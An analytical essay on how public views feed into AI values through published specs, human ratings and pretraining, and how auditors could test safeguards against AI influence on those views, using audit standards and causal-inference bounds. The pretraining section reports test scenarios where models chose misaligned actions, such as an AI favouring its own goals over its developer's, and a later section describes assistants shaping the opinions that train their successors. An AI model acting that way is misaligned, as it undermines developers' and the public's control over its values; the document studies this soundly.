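# Auditing safeguards against AI capture of collective values

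## How public views become AI values, and how AI can alter those views

Companies that build AI assistants have to decide how those assistants should behave, such as when to refuse a request, how to handle a political argument, and whether to offer an opinion. They set this behaviour through training, and the effort to make it match what people want is called alignment. Some developers now ask the public for guidance. They are looking for collective values, which are the views of a public, or of a sample representing it, on how AI should behave or what it should serve.

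The same public also uses AI, and AI helps collect and interpret the public's answers. So an AI system can affect the values its successors learn to follow. Developers can adopt rules to prevent this, and outside auditors can check whether those rules work. How much auditors could establish depends on how public views get into a model.

### Three routes into a model

The most visible route from public views to AI values is a written document. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a statement of intended behaviour, usually up to three months ahead of what current models do. It contains hard rules that no user can override and defaults, such as tone, that users can change. Staff revise it in response to feedback forms, published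 criticism, organised public input and problems they find themselves. The latest version, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced in October 2026, groups the guidance under five values.

A document like this affects an AI's behaviour only through training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a given principle, and the developer trains the assistant on those picks. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 trial of the method using principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to draft. Developers keep revising their documents, so they can seek public input repeatedly. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes making this process permanent, with citizens continually redeveloping the text and developers aligning their models to it. By each new round, the public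 would have spent longer using AI.

Human ratings are a less conspicuous route. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks into three parts, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with the reward model without drifting too far from where it started. Nothing in the method requires the raters to be a representative sample of anyone. The two answers that each rater compares come from a language model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, so people choose within a range that AI has already fixed. The usual formula for the reward model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

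P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap between the scores is about 0.41. The next step can magnify that gap considerably. If an assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty on drift has a weight of 0.1, the training objective is maximized when the assistant gives answer A about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters prefer it. A modest change in opinion that crosses the 50% line can therefore reverse what the assistant does.

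The last route, pretraining, needs no consultation. In this first stage of training, models learn from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, including what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether that writing affects the resulting model. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments), and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two got the ordinary text plus invented documents, roughly 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

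The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its own successor has to choose between the developer's goals and its own. The researchers wrote their documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held the rest back to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
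| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Differences between the models survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It is less clear that text about badly behaved AI makes models worse. Training on stories of bad AI had no effect on the held-out questions, and after the later training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The filtering result is therefore the best evidence that everyday talk about AI does damage.

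The experiment shows that this route exists for collective values, but it provides little evidence of how much ordinary public opinion affects AI through it. The scenarios test safe conduct rather than contested moral opinion, and the researchers supplied thousands of documents per matched question, whereas a real shift in public mood would be far more diffuse. Other AI models wrote the nearly 15 million added documents, so the experiment also shows that AI-written text can change how a later AI behaves.

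### Where AI can enter

In a fictional case, a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen people whether its assistant should give its own opinion on contested moral questions when a user asks, and 600 of them say yes. Everyone also writes a few sentences explaining their answer, and an AI system sorts these reasons into groups. The developer reads the count and the groups, then writes a rule that lets the assistant share its opinion.

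AI may have affected this result through upstream influence, which reaches people's views before any developer asks for them. Many of the 1,000 respondents will have used AI assistants for years. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that chatbots influence beliefs through selective facts, built-in assumptions and agreeableness, often without the user noticing. Randomised experiments, some of which are collected in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), have found that AI can shift people's views on policy. AI may also influence people's views of how assistants should behave without making any argument. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default, which businesses that build on Claude can switch off. Respondents might regard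 whichever behaviour they are used to as normal, whether that is the reticence of this default or the opinions of a companion app they have used for a year.

AI can also take part in the process that turns public views into AI values. Someone has to word the questions, and asking whether an AI should "share its honest view" will draw different answers from asking whether it should "take sides". Someone also has to draft the answer options, sort the replies and propose a rule. AI can do all of these jobs, and developers already use it for some of them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used models to write the answers that participants ranked and to propose changes to the Spec. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for input on the constitution and uses Claude to rank responses for training. For Anthropic's study *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked users about their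 hopes and fears.

Sorting can affect the result as much as any of these jobs, even though it looks the most clerical. Suppose that 150 of the 600 people who said yes added the condition that the assistant first set out the other side. If the software files them under "wants opinions", the condition is lost. The count of 600 is still correct, but the developer then writes an unconditional rule that only 450 people, a minority, asked for. People can also influence what free-text answers say. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that these answers often fill up with political slogans, and that a system unable to tell a slogan from the value behind it is vulnerable to whoever controls the framing.

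AI influence on the developer's process is much easier to audit than AI influence on the views people bring to it, because the developer runs the process and can keep records of every step. The conversations that shaped 1,000 people's views took place over years, on many companies' products, and mostly in private.

### The loop

Suppose the developer in the example adopts its rule, and the next version of the assistant gives its opinion on euthanasia or eating meat when asked. Two years later the developer surveys a fresh 1,000 people, and 700 say yes. Some of the increase may come from people who tried the feature and found it useful, and some from habit or from the assistant's effective defense of its own practice. The developer sees only a stronger mandate and widens the rule. It is now aligning its model to views that an earlier model helped form.

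*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this loop mathematically. A group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also consults the AI, whose estimate pools what everyone has reported. People treat the AI's answer as new evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They therefore count those opinions twice, grow more confident, and report the result back to the AI, which pools it again. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI. The group finds the true value if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but always becomes highly confident in a false value if it is greater than 1. With 100 people and one AI, the group fails even if both weights are just above 0.1.

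That threshold looks alarmingly low for a product with millions of users, but size alone doesn't guarantee the bad outcome, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out conversation between people and outside fact-checking, and it assumes there is a true value for the group to miss, which may not be so for questions about an assistant's moral opinions. Double counting is still a problem outside the model. A developer that treats 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent judgements is making a mistake if many of them come from one source. Qiu and colleagues point to the same error in ordinary training, where developers assume human ratings are independent of the model being rated.

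A loop can alter values even when the AI has none of its own to promote. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model people with personal assistants. At each step the assistant's picture of its user moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's present values. The user's values move a fraction α towards the assistant's picture, and a fraction w towards whatever values suit current circumstances. Now let circumstances change at a steady speed v. Leaving out social influence and random variation, the equations imply that people end up lagging behind their circumstances by

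(v / w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant's influence, the lag would be v/w. If α is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, the lag triples. People's values change more slowly even though the assistant only reflects their own past values back at them. However, nobody has measured α for a real population, and the weights in Qiu and colleagues' model are also assumptions, so we would need data to tell whether the actual loop is strong enough to matter.

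### Capture, safeguard and audit

AI capture is AI influence on collective values, intended or not, that is large enough to change the rules or training targets a developer draws from them. In the example, capture has occurred if the developer would have written a different rule without AI's influence on the result. AI can also affect the result without capture. If AI use moved 20 people from no to yes, the majority would have been 580 without it, and the count alone would have led to the same rule.

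The definition of capture leaves out intent because capture can happen without a manipulator, as when a sorting program has an accidental quirk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes deciding what one wants in the first place. On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Manipulation is a deliberate attempt by a company, a government or an AI system to move opinion in a chosen direction, and if it fails, there is no capture.

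Ordinary learning is harder to separate out. A respondent who asks an assistant for the arguments on both sides, checks them and changes her mind has learned as people always have from books and friends. Qiu and colleagues say that this kind of influence need not be harmful, and Tomašev and colleagues draw on philosophers who argue against tying people to their present values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the premise that AI will inevitably shape preferences and focuses on which forms of influence are acceptable.

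Learning concerns how one person's view changes, whereas capture concerns what happens to the collective result, and both can occur at once. If 120 people changed their answer to yes through careful reading with an assistant, and the majority depends on them, the definition counts this as capture even though each of them learned honestly. This is awkward, but having an auditor grade thousands of private changes of mind seems worse. It is more workable to measure the influence first and let the public, or whoever sets the rules of the exercise, decide how much of it to accept.

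Such decisions take the form of safeguards, which are rules or procedures meant to keep AI influence out of a value-setting process or within stated limits. A value-setting process is the series of steps a developer takes to turn public views into rules or training data. The developer in the example might prohibit using its own model to draft the question, or require people to sort 100 of the written reasons by hand without seeing the AI's labels.

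In an audit, someone independent of the people who ran the process examines such safeguards against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. For the hand-sorting rule, an auditor could ask for the 100 readings, find out who made them and when, and compare them with the AI's labels. These checks would not reveal what the 1,000 respondents had heard from AI before they received the survey.

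## The two claims an auditor can be asked to confirm

An auditor who checks the 100 hand-sorted reasons in the fictional example tests whether the developer did what it promised. But readers of her report probably want to know whether the assistant's new rule reflects what the public thinks or what AI has led the public to think. That is a separate claim and needs different evidence.

Process conformance is the claim that the developer carried out the prescribed steps as prescribed. To confirm it, the auditor compares records of the consultation with a written protocol. She might sign a sentence like this:

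> In our opinion, the developer conducted its consultation of 1,000 people, in all material respects, in accordance with its published protocol.

Outcome assurance is the claim that AI influence did not materially change the result. Here the auditor has to compare the actual result with the no-AI counterfactual, which is the result the same public would have reached had AI not influenced it. The sentence would be:

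> In our opinion, the developer's rule is, in all material respects, the rule it would have drawn from this public if AI had not influenced people's views or the handling of their answers.

This sentence is true if capture has not occurred and false if it has.

### Four combinations

Suppose the developer's protocol includes both safeguards, requiring staff to word the question without AI and to sort 100 randomly chosen reasons by hand. As before, 600 people say yes. The claims of process conformance and outcome assurance can then each be true or false.

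| | AI did not change the rule | AI changed the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Developer followed the protocol** | Earlier use of assistants had moved 20 people from no to yes. Without it, 580 would have said yes, and the rule would be the same. | Earlier use of assistants had moved 120 people from no to yes. Without it, only 480 would have said yes. |
| **Developer broke the protocol** | The model worded the question and nobody sorted any reasons by hand. By luck, the wording was neutral and the AI's labels were accurate. | Nobody sorted any reasons by hand. The software dropped a condition that 150 people had attached to their yes, and the developer wrote an unconditional rule. |

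The case of the 120 persuaded people is the most troubling for an auditor. She could inspect every record the developer holds and find no fault, because these people changed their minds before the survey began. A flawless process can therefore still produce an influenced result. The lucky developer's staff ignored both safeguards and still arrived at the rule the public would have chosen without AI, so a careless process doesn't prove that capture occurred.

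Process conformance is still some evidence about the outcome. If people had sorted 100 random reasons by hand, they would have seen the missing condition about 15 times, and the developer could have corrected the rule. But this evidence covers only the influences that the safeguards address, and neither safeguard addresses years of earlier conversations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but her finding misleads people about the whole. Treating process conformance as assurance about the outcome would be such an error.

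### Is a fair process enough?

A developer might answer that outcome assurance is unnecessary. We accept the winner of a fair election without asking how voters formed their opinions, so perhaps we should accept the result of a fair consultation too.

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) gives the standard account of when a procedure can justify its result. In perfect procedural justice, we know independently what the right result is and have a procedure that guarantees it. If two people want to divide a cake equally, one can cut and the other choose. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no procedure always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but a court that follows every rule can convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. When people make fair bets, any resulting distribution of the money is fair,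 provided they actually followed the rules.

The steps of a consultation fit different parts of this scheme. Counting 1,000 answers is close to dividing the cake, since there is a correct number and a careful recount will find it. Sorting the written reasons is more like a trial, because even a conscientious reader can misunderstand what respondents meant. Choosing whether an assistant should give its opinion on euthanasia looks more like a bet, at least to someone who thinks the right answer is simply whatever the public decides.

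The argument that process conformance is enough relies on this last comparison:

1. No independent standard settles how an assistant should handle contested moral questions.
2. Where there is no independent standard, a fair procedure makes its result fair, provided that people actually follow it.
3. The developer's protocol is a fair procedure.
4. The developer followed its protocol.
5. Therefore the resulting rule is fair, and the public has reason to accept it as legitimate.

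An auditor can use the developer's records to confirm that it followed its protocol, but not to determine whether the protocol is fair. It isn't obvious how anyone would determine that. *Procedural Justice and Affirmative Action*, a philosophical paper on equal opportunity, calls the question of what makes a procedure just "surprisingly under-theorized".

The main objection is that people form their views before a consultation collects them. *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality* explains that, on Rawls's account, a result gets its fairness from the circumstances in which people choose, so following fair rules is not enough if those circumstances are unfair. Bets on an honest horse race would not distribute money fairly if the bookmaker had spent years quietly advising his customers which horses to back. Similarly, a developer can treat all 1,000 answers with perfect care and still pass on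 any influence its assistants had earlier on the people who gave them.

Defenders of the process can reply that earlier influences have shaped every public's views. Rawls acknowledged that nobody enters society voluntarily, and that the position people are born into affects their prospects. Parents, schools, churches and newspapers all shape opinion before a vote. If earlier influence alone made a result illegitimate, no public would ever have made a legitimate decision.

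This reply seems right against anyone who demands views free of all influence, since no such views exist, but it is less convincing against a narrower complaint about the developer. The company that runs the consultation also sells the assistant that many respondents have been talking to, and it may profit from the rule they endorse. One product can also push a large share of respondents in the same direction, whereas their parents presumably disagreed with one another. Outcome assurance could meet this reply by naming the source of influence and setting a limit. For example, it could state that the developer's own assistants did not raise the share of yes answers by more than five percentage points.

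Even if the argument for process conformance succeeds, it establishes only legitimacy. It gives people a reason to accept the rule whether or not AI changed the result, but no evidence that AI didn't change it. A developer relying on this argument can say that it consulted the public fairly, but has no basis for claiming that the public's answer was independent of AI.

### How auditors handle claims they cannot fully test

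Professional auditors regularly deal with claims that they can test only in part. For subjects other than past financial accounts, such as sustainability reports or compliance with a law, many follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

An auditor working under ISAE 3000 begins with criteria, the benchmarks she will use to judge the claim. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors could apply them in similar circumstances with reasonably consistent results. "People sorted 100 randomly chosen reasons before seeing the AI's labels" is a much better criterion than "The developer respected the public's real views", which is too vague to qualify. The auditor must also expect to be able to get the evidence she needs, and should normally refuse the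 job if she doesn't.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapt this approach to algorithms, drawing on their audits of hiring software under a New York City law. Their criteria must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence she can obtain during the audit. She can run the tests herself (direct assessment) or evaluate tests the company has run (indirect verification). They build their procedures on indirect verification, partly because auditors may not be able to judge their own tests impartially. In the example, an auditor could re-sort the 100 reasons or examine the developer's records of the sorting. Indirect verification works well for process conformance, but it would help with outcome assurance only if the developer had already done a good study of AI's influence on its respondents.

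The choice of criteria can determine the verdict. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because its false-alarm rate differed between racial groups. The developer replied that it met another standard of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to indicate the same risk in every group. Both sides could support their claims with the same data. Auditors of AI influence could easily have a similar dispute. In the case of the dropped condition, the result passes if the criterion is the count but fails if it is the rule.

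#### Materiality

Both specimen sentences contain the phrase "in all material respects". Under ISAE 3000, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people relying on the report. In the example, a natural threshold for the count is 100 people, because if AI moved that many from no to yes, there would have been no majority without it.

Small influences can add up. If a model's wording of the question led 30 people to say yes, its list of sample answers led another 35, and earlier use of assistants led another 40, none of these would be material alone. Without all three, though, only 495 people would have said yes, 105 fewer. The IAASB warns auditors against planning only for errors that are individually material. Auditors must also consider qualitative factors such as the wording of a narrative, so the lost condition can be material too.

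#### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states her opinion positively, as in the specimen sentences. She still can't be certain, because she tests samples and most of her evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited assurance, she does less work and accepts more risk. She concludes that, based on the procedures she performed, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. She must also tell readers that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

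ISAE 3000 largely rules out limited assurance as a solution for a claim as hard to test as outcome assurance. An auditor who can't find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. A subject that nobody can measure consistently is unsuitable for both levels, and the no-AI counterfactual may well be unsuitable because nobody can observe it.

The standard allows an auditor to examine one measurable part of a larger subject, as long as readers won't mistake that part for the whole. She may also give separate conclusions on different parts, at different levels of assurance. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a sample report that combines reasonable and limited assurance. An auditor of the fictional consultation could therefore give reasonable assurance that the developer followed its protocol and limited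 assurance that the question's wording did not materially affect the answers. She could exclude the respondents' earlier use of AI from her report's scope, and say so prominently.

#### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions

If an auditor finds a material problem, or can't get evidence about something that could be material, she has to modify her conclusion. She gives a qualified conclusion when the problem is confined to one area. For instance, she might conclude that the developer followed its protocol "except for" the hand-sorting, because staff sorted only 60 reasons. She gives an adverse conclusion when the claim is wrong as a whole, for example if the model worded the question, sorted every reason and wrote the rule. She disclaims a conclusion when missing evidence prevents her from judging the claim at all, perhaps because the developer deleted the participants' original answers.

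An adverse conclusion and a disclaimer both look bad for the developer, but a disclaimer means only that the auditor doesn't know whether the claim is true. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors must label their overall opinion positive, positive with comments, or negative, so someone who reads only a "negative" label can't tell whether the platform failed or the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an ISAE 3000 audit of the social network X by the accounting firm BDO, gives a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 requirements. It gives no conclusion on ten others, because the European Commission was investigating them and BDO could not obtain the documents behind the investigation. The overall opinion was therefore "negative", although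 BDO would otherwise have chosen "positive with comments".

The reader also cannot tell from an overall opinion how serious a failure was, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Google (2025), replying to its own audit, objected that it had received negative overall opinions despite meeting 94% of the audited obligations, and that a negative conclusion may concern only documentation. Google has an obvious interest in making this point, but it describes the reporting rule correctly. For the second annual round, Gjorgjiev (2026) counted 19 negative overall opinions, one positive and one positive with comments.

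These audits also provide some evidence of what happens when regulators ask auditors about outcomes without giving them settled criteria. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round. Nearly every auditor reached a positive conclusion on the narrow duty to keep documents from risk assessments. The law also requires platforms to identify and reduce risks to civic discourse, which is much closer to a claim about outcomes. For that duty, the auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a risk-assessment process and linked the risks they found to countermeasures. The auditors had few benchmarks to work with, though critics regard such audits as empty formalities. BDO's report makes X itself responsible for developing benchmarks where the law needs them. If a developer asked an auditor for assurance about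 outcomes, with no definition of AI influence or limit on it, the auditor would have the same reason to check paperwork instead.

### Why finding no influence proves less than finding some

More access to the developer would help with part of the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, each with a sample conclusion and a list of what an audit at that level would miss. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system and might report that they "found no evidence" that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They could miss abilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal. At the next level, they spend months with internal records and can confirm that a company followed its release procedure. The highest level, which the proposal describes as infeasible today, would use protected logs and unannounced inspections to catch a company determined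 to cheat.

Prices range from roughly $300,000–$600,000 for a basic audit to several million dollars a year at the upper levels. For a value-setting process, most of that money would buy stronger evidence that the process was followed.

Auditors need tests of influence to learn about outcomes, but these tests are better at showing influence than at ruling it out. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes a well-known example of what social scientists call an "audit study", a kind of field experiment. Researchers answered job advertisements with similar résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback, which is strong evidence against any claim that these employers treated applicants equally. Equal callback rates would have been much weaker evidence for that claim, because employers might still have discriminated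 at interview, in other occupations, or by an amount too small for the study to detect.

A test's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the developer's model worded the question, in breach of the protocol, and the auditor wants to know whether this changed the answers. She surveys 1,000 new people, giving a random half the model's wording and the other half a version written by staff. She reports an effect if chance alone would produce a gap that large between the halves less than 5% of the time. If the model's wording raises the share of yes answers from 50% to 60%, her test has about a 90% chance of detecting it. If the increase is from 55% to 60%, the chance is about 36%.

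When the test finds nothing, the auditor should update her beliefs according to its power:

odds of the effect after the test = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − 0.05).

If an auditor starts with even odds between a ten-point effect and no effect, finding no effect lowers the probability of a ten-point effect from 50% to about 10%. If she starts with even odds between a five-point effect and no effect, the same finding lowers the probability only to about 40%.

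The same test cannot detect influence that reached both halves of the sample. If years of using assistants had made everyone more favourable to the idea, the gap between the two wordings could still be zero. Even with a sample of a million people, the test's power to detect this influence is no better than its 5% false-alarm rate, and putting 0.05 into the formula as the power leaves the odds unchanged.

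A positive finding can also prove less than it seems to. With enough respondents, an auditor could detect a one-point effect that did not change the rule. That would refute a claim that AI had no influence at all, but it would not refute outcome assurance. To do that, she needs an effect large enough to change the rule, and reason to think that no other AI influence cancelled it out.

Confirming process conformance is easier because a protocol contains a finite list of steps. An auditor with complete and genuine records can check all 100 hand-sorted reasons, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways AI might have influenced 1,000 people. For outcomes, she can at least report the limits of each test. If 60% of people say yes under both wordings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about six percentage points in either direction. She could then sign a narrower sentence:

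> At 95% confidence, using the model's wording instead of the staff's changed the share of yes answers by no more than about six percentage points. We did not test the effect of respondents' earlier use of AI.

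## Why the views people would hold without AI cannot be observed

An auditor has good reason to leave respondents' earlier use of AI out of her report, because the developer has no record of what they would have said without AI and the respondents can only guess.

### Two potential answers, one observed

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each respondent in the fictional consultation has two potential answers to the question of whether the assistant should share its opinions. Y(1) is the answer she gives if AI has influenced her, and Y(0) is the answer she gives if it hasn't. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the effect of AI on her answer is

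Y(1) − Y(0).

The effect of AI on a person's answer to a yes-or-no survey question is 1 if AI moved her from no to yes, −1 if AI moved her from yes to no, and 0 if AI made no difference. The survey records either her answer with AI or her answer without it, but not both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both answers in the same person, so nobody can observe the effect.

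When an AI user says yes, we therefore can't tell from her answer alone whether she would have said yes without AI or whether AI changed her mind. Asking her won't settle the question, because chatbots can change people's beliefs without their noticing.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing else changes. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a dark room light up assumes it would otherwise have stayed dark. That is reasonable for a room, but people's opinions change for many reasons, and a user who gives up her assistant for a month keeps what she learned from it. The other way is to estimate the average effect on a group instead of the effect on each person. If researchers assign a treatment at random, the treated and untreated groups would have given about the same answers on average without it, so the difference between them estimates its average effect.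 Researchers can randomly assign people to a new conversation with a chatbot and measure how much it changes their views, but nobody randomised who took up AI assistants over the past few years.

### Comparing users with non-users

Suppose the developer's survey also asked whether people use an AI assistant, with these results:

| | Yes | No | Share saying yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 users | 450 | 250 | 64% |
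| 300 non-users | 150 | 150 | 50% |

It is tempting to conclude that AI raised support among its users by 14 percentage points. Holland calls a gap like this the prima facie causal effect, and shows that it can differ from the real one. Here, if AI hasn't influenced the non-users,

observed gap = average effect of AI on users + gap that would have existed anyway.

The survey measures only the total gap between users' and non-users' answers, not how much of it AI caused. People chose whether to use AI, and their reasons may also affect their answers. Suppose 80% of technology enthusiasts and 40% of everyone else answer yes to a question, and AI has influenced no one's answer. If enthusiasts make up 60% of users but only 24% of non-users, about 64% of users and 50% of non-users will say yes, a gap due entirely to enthusiasm.

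The error can also go the other way. Perhaps many users want a quiet tool for work, and only 40% of users would have said yes without AI's influence. In that case AI raised support among users by 24 points, and the observed gap understates AI's effect.

The auditor could compare users and non-users of the same age and education, but differences due to anything she hasn't measured would remain. She could also match people on their enthusiasm for technology, but she can measure it only now, and using AI may have made some of them enthusiastic.

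### Influence that reaches non-users

The comparison also assumes that AI hasn't influenced the non-users. But a man who has never used a chatbot may hear his sister repeat an argument she got from one, read a column a journalist drafted with AI, or have a teacher who used it to plan lessons. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's outcome depends on the treatment other people receive. Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, give the example of a voter who hears a persuasive appeal and then talks to friends, who may change their minds too.

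An experiment in Kenya shows how much a comparison can be distorted when a programme also affects people who receive nothing from it. Researchers randomly chose villages, then gave about $400 to a random half of the households in each. Three years later, recipients were consuming an average of $235 a month, compared with $188 for neighbours who had received nothing and $217 for households in villages without the programme. Of the $47 gap between recipients and their neighbours, $29 came from the neighbours consuming less than households in villages without the programme, so the neighbours were a poor guide to life without it.

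Users and non-users in the same country can affect each other, as neighbours in the same village can. With opinions, this would probably distort an auditor's comparison in the opposite direction from the village case, making AI's influence look smaller than it is, because people tend to pass on the views they have adopted. If that influence raised support equally in both groups, the gap between them would not change, as in the test of the two question wordings.

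The Kenyan researchers had untouched villages to compare with. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, similarly suggests treating whole clusters of online platform users who have few ties to anyone outside their cluster. This could work for a new feature that a developer releases in a few places first, but it is much harder for influence that has already spread through national media and schools.

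*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) examines what researchers can learn when spillovers reach everyone. If nobody knows how strongly each person was exposed, comparing people cannot recover any of the effects the paper defines. Researchers can instead forecast from data collected before the treatment and compare the forecast with what happened. This can recover the overall effect on a population without a map of who influenced whom, but only if opinion without the treatment is stable enough to predict, an assumption that becomes harder to defend as the years pass. The developer would also need a series of answers to the same question from before people had assistants. It has none, though national surveys do offer such trends for older moral questions.

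### Worst-case bounds

An auditor without a comparison group can still calculate the range of possible no-AI results by replacing every missing answer with the lowest value it could have, then with the highest. James Robins and Charles Manski developed this method independently around 1990, and *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) gives the derivation. Treating the 1,000 respondents as the whole public leaves sampling error out of the calculation.

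Assume for now that AI has not influenced the non-users, so their 150 yes answers are also their no-AI answers. The auditor is missing the no-AI answers of the 700 users. If q is the share of users who would have said yes without AI, then

support without AI = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × q.

Without AI, support would have been 15% if none of the users had said yes (q = 0) and 85% if all of them had (q = 1). Actual support was 60%, so AI may have raised it by as much as 45 points or lowered it by as much as 25. The range is 70 points wide because 70% of the public uses AI. If 95% did, it would be 95 points wide.

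These bounds assume no interference. If AI has also influenced the non-users' answers, the auditor is missing all 1,000 no-AI answers, and support without AI could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

A larger survey would not solve this problem, because the views each additional user would hold without AI would also be missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. A survey of a million people with the same proportions would therefore leave the same bounds.

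*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers and dropped them because they were often so wide. In the example they can never rule out the possibility that AI had no effect. To narrow them, the auditor has to make assumptions about the missing answers, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting what each assumption contributes. If AI has not influenced the non-users, the results are:

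| Assumption about the 700 users | Support without AI |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15% to 85% |
| AI moved nobody from yes to no | 15% to 60% |
| Without AI, users would have been at least as favourable as non-users | 50% to 85% |
| Both of the above | 50% to 60% |
| Without AI, users would have answered just as non-users did | 50% |

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The last row gives a single figure, but it relies on the same assumption that made the simple comparison misleading. Manski argues that assumptions of this type are rarely credible outside a randomised experiment. It is also hard to believe that AI moved nobody from yes to no, since some users must have heard an assistant's opinion on abortion and decided they did not want to hear more of its opinions.

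The assumption that users were already at least as favourable as non-users is more plausible, since people who distrust AI probably tend to avoid it. It also implies that support without AI would have been at least 50%, so AI could at worst have turned a tie into a majority. Richardson and colleagues show how much a similar assumption can narrow the bounds in a hypothetical study of 2,000 HIV patients, 1,400 of whom chose to take the drug AZT. The worst-case bounds run from a 70-point reduction in the risk of death to a 30-point increase. If the patients who chose AZT were at least as likely to die as the others under the same treatment, the drug reduced the risk by at least 48 points. Doctors might know enough about those patients to defend that assumption, but an auditor has less evidence about what sort of person takes up AI.

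Bounds can also leave out evidence that an auditor has. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two datasets can produce the same bounds even though only one contains good evidence of an effect in some group of people. If an experiment has shown that AI changed the views of one group of respondents, the auditor should report that result alongside the bounds.

### How much influence would it take?

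An auditor can avoid guessing at the missing answers by calculating how large AI's effect would have to be to reverse the result. This is the tipping point. For the majority in the example, it is a net shift of 100 people to yes, the same number as the materiality threshold. If AI influenced only the 700 users, that is

(600 − 500) / 700 ≈ 14 percentage points.

The figure is net because AI can move people both ways. For example, it might have moved 130 users to yes and 30 to no. Whatever the split, at least 100 of the 450 users who said yes, more than a fifth, would have said no without AI. If AI reached the non-users too, the same net change of 100 people is spread over all 1,000, so an average shift of 10 points is enough to produce it.

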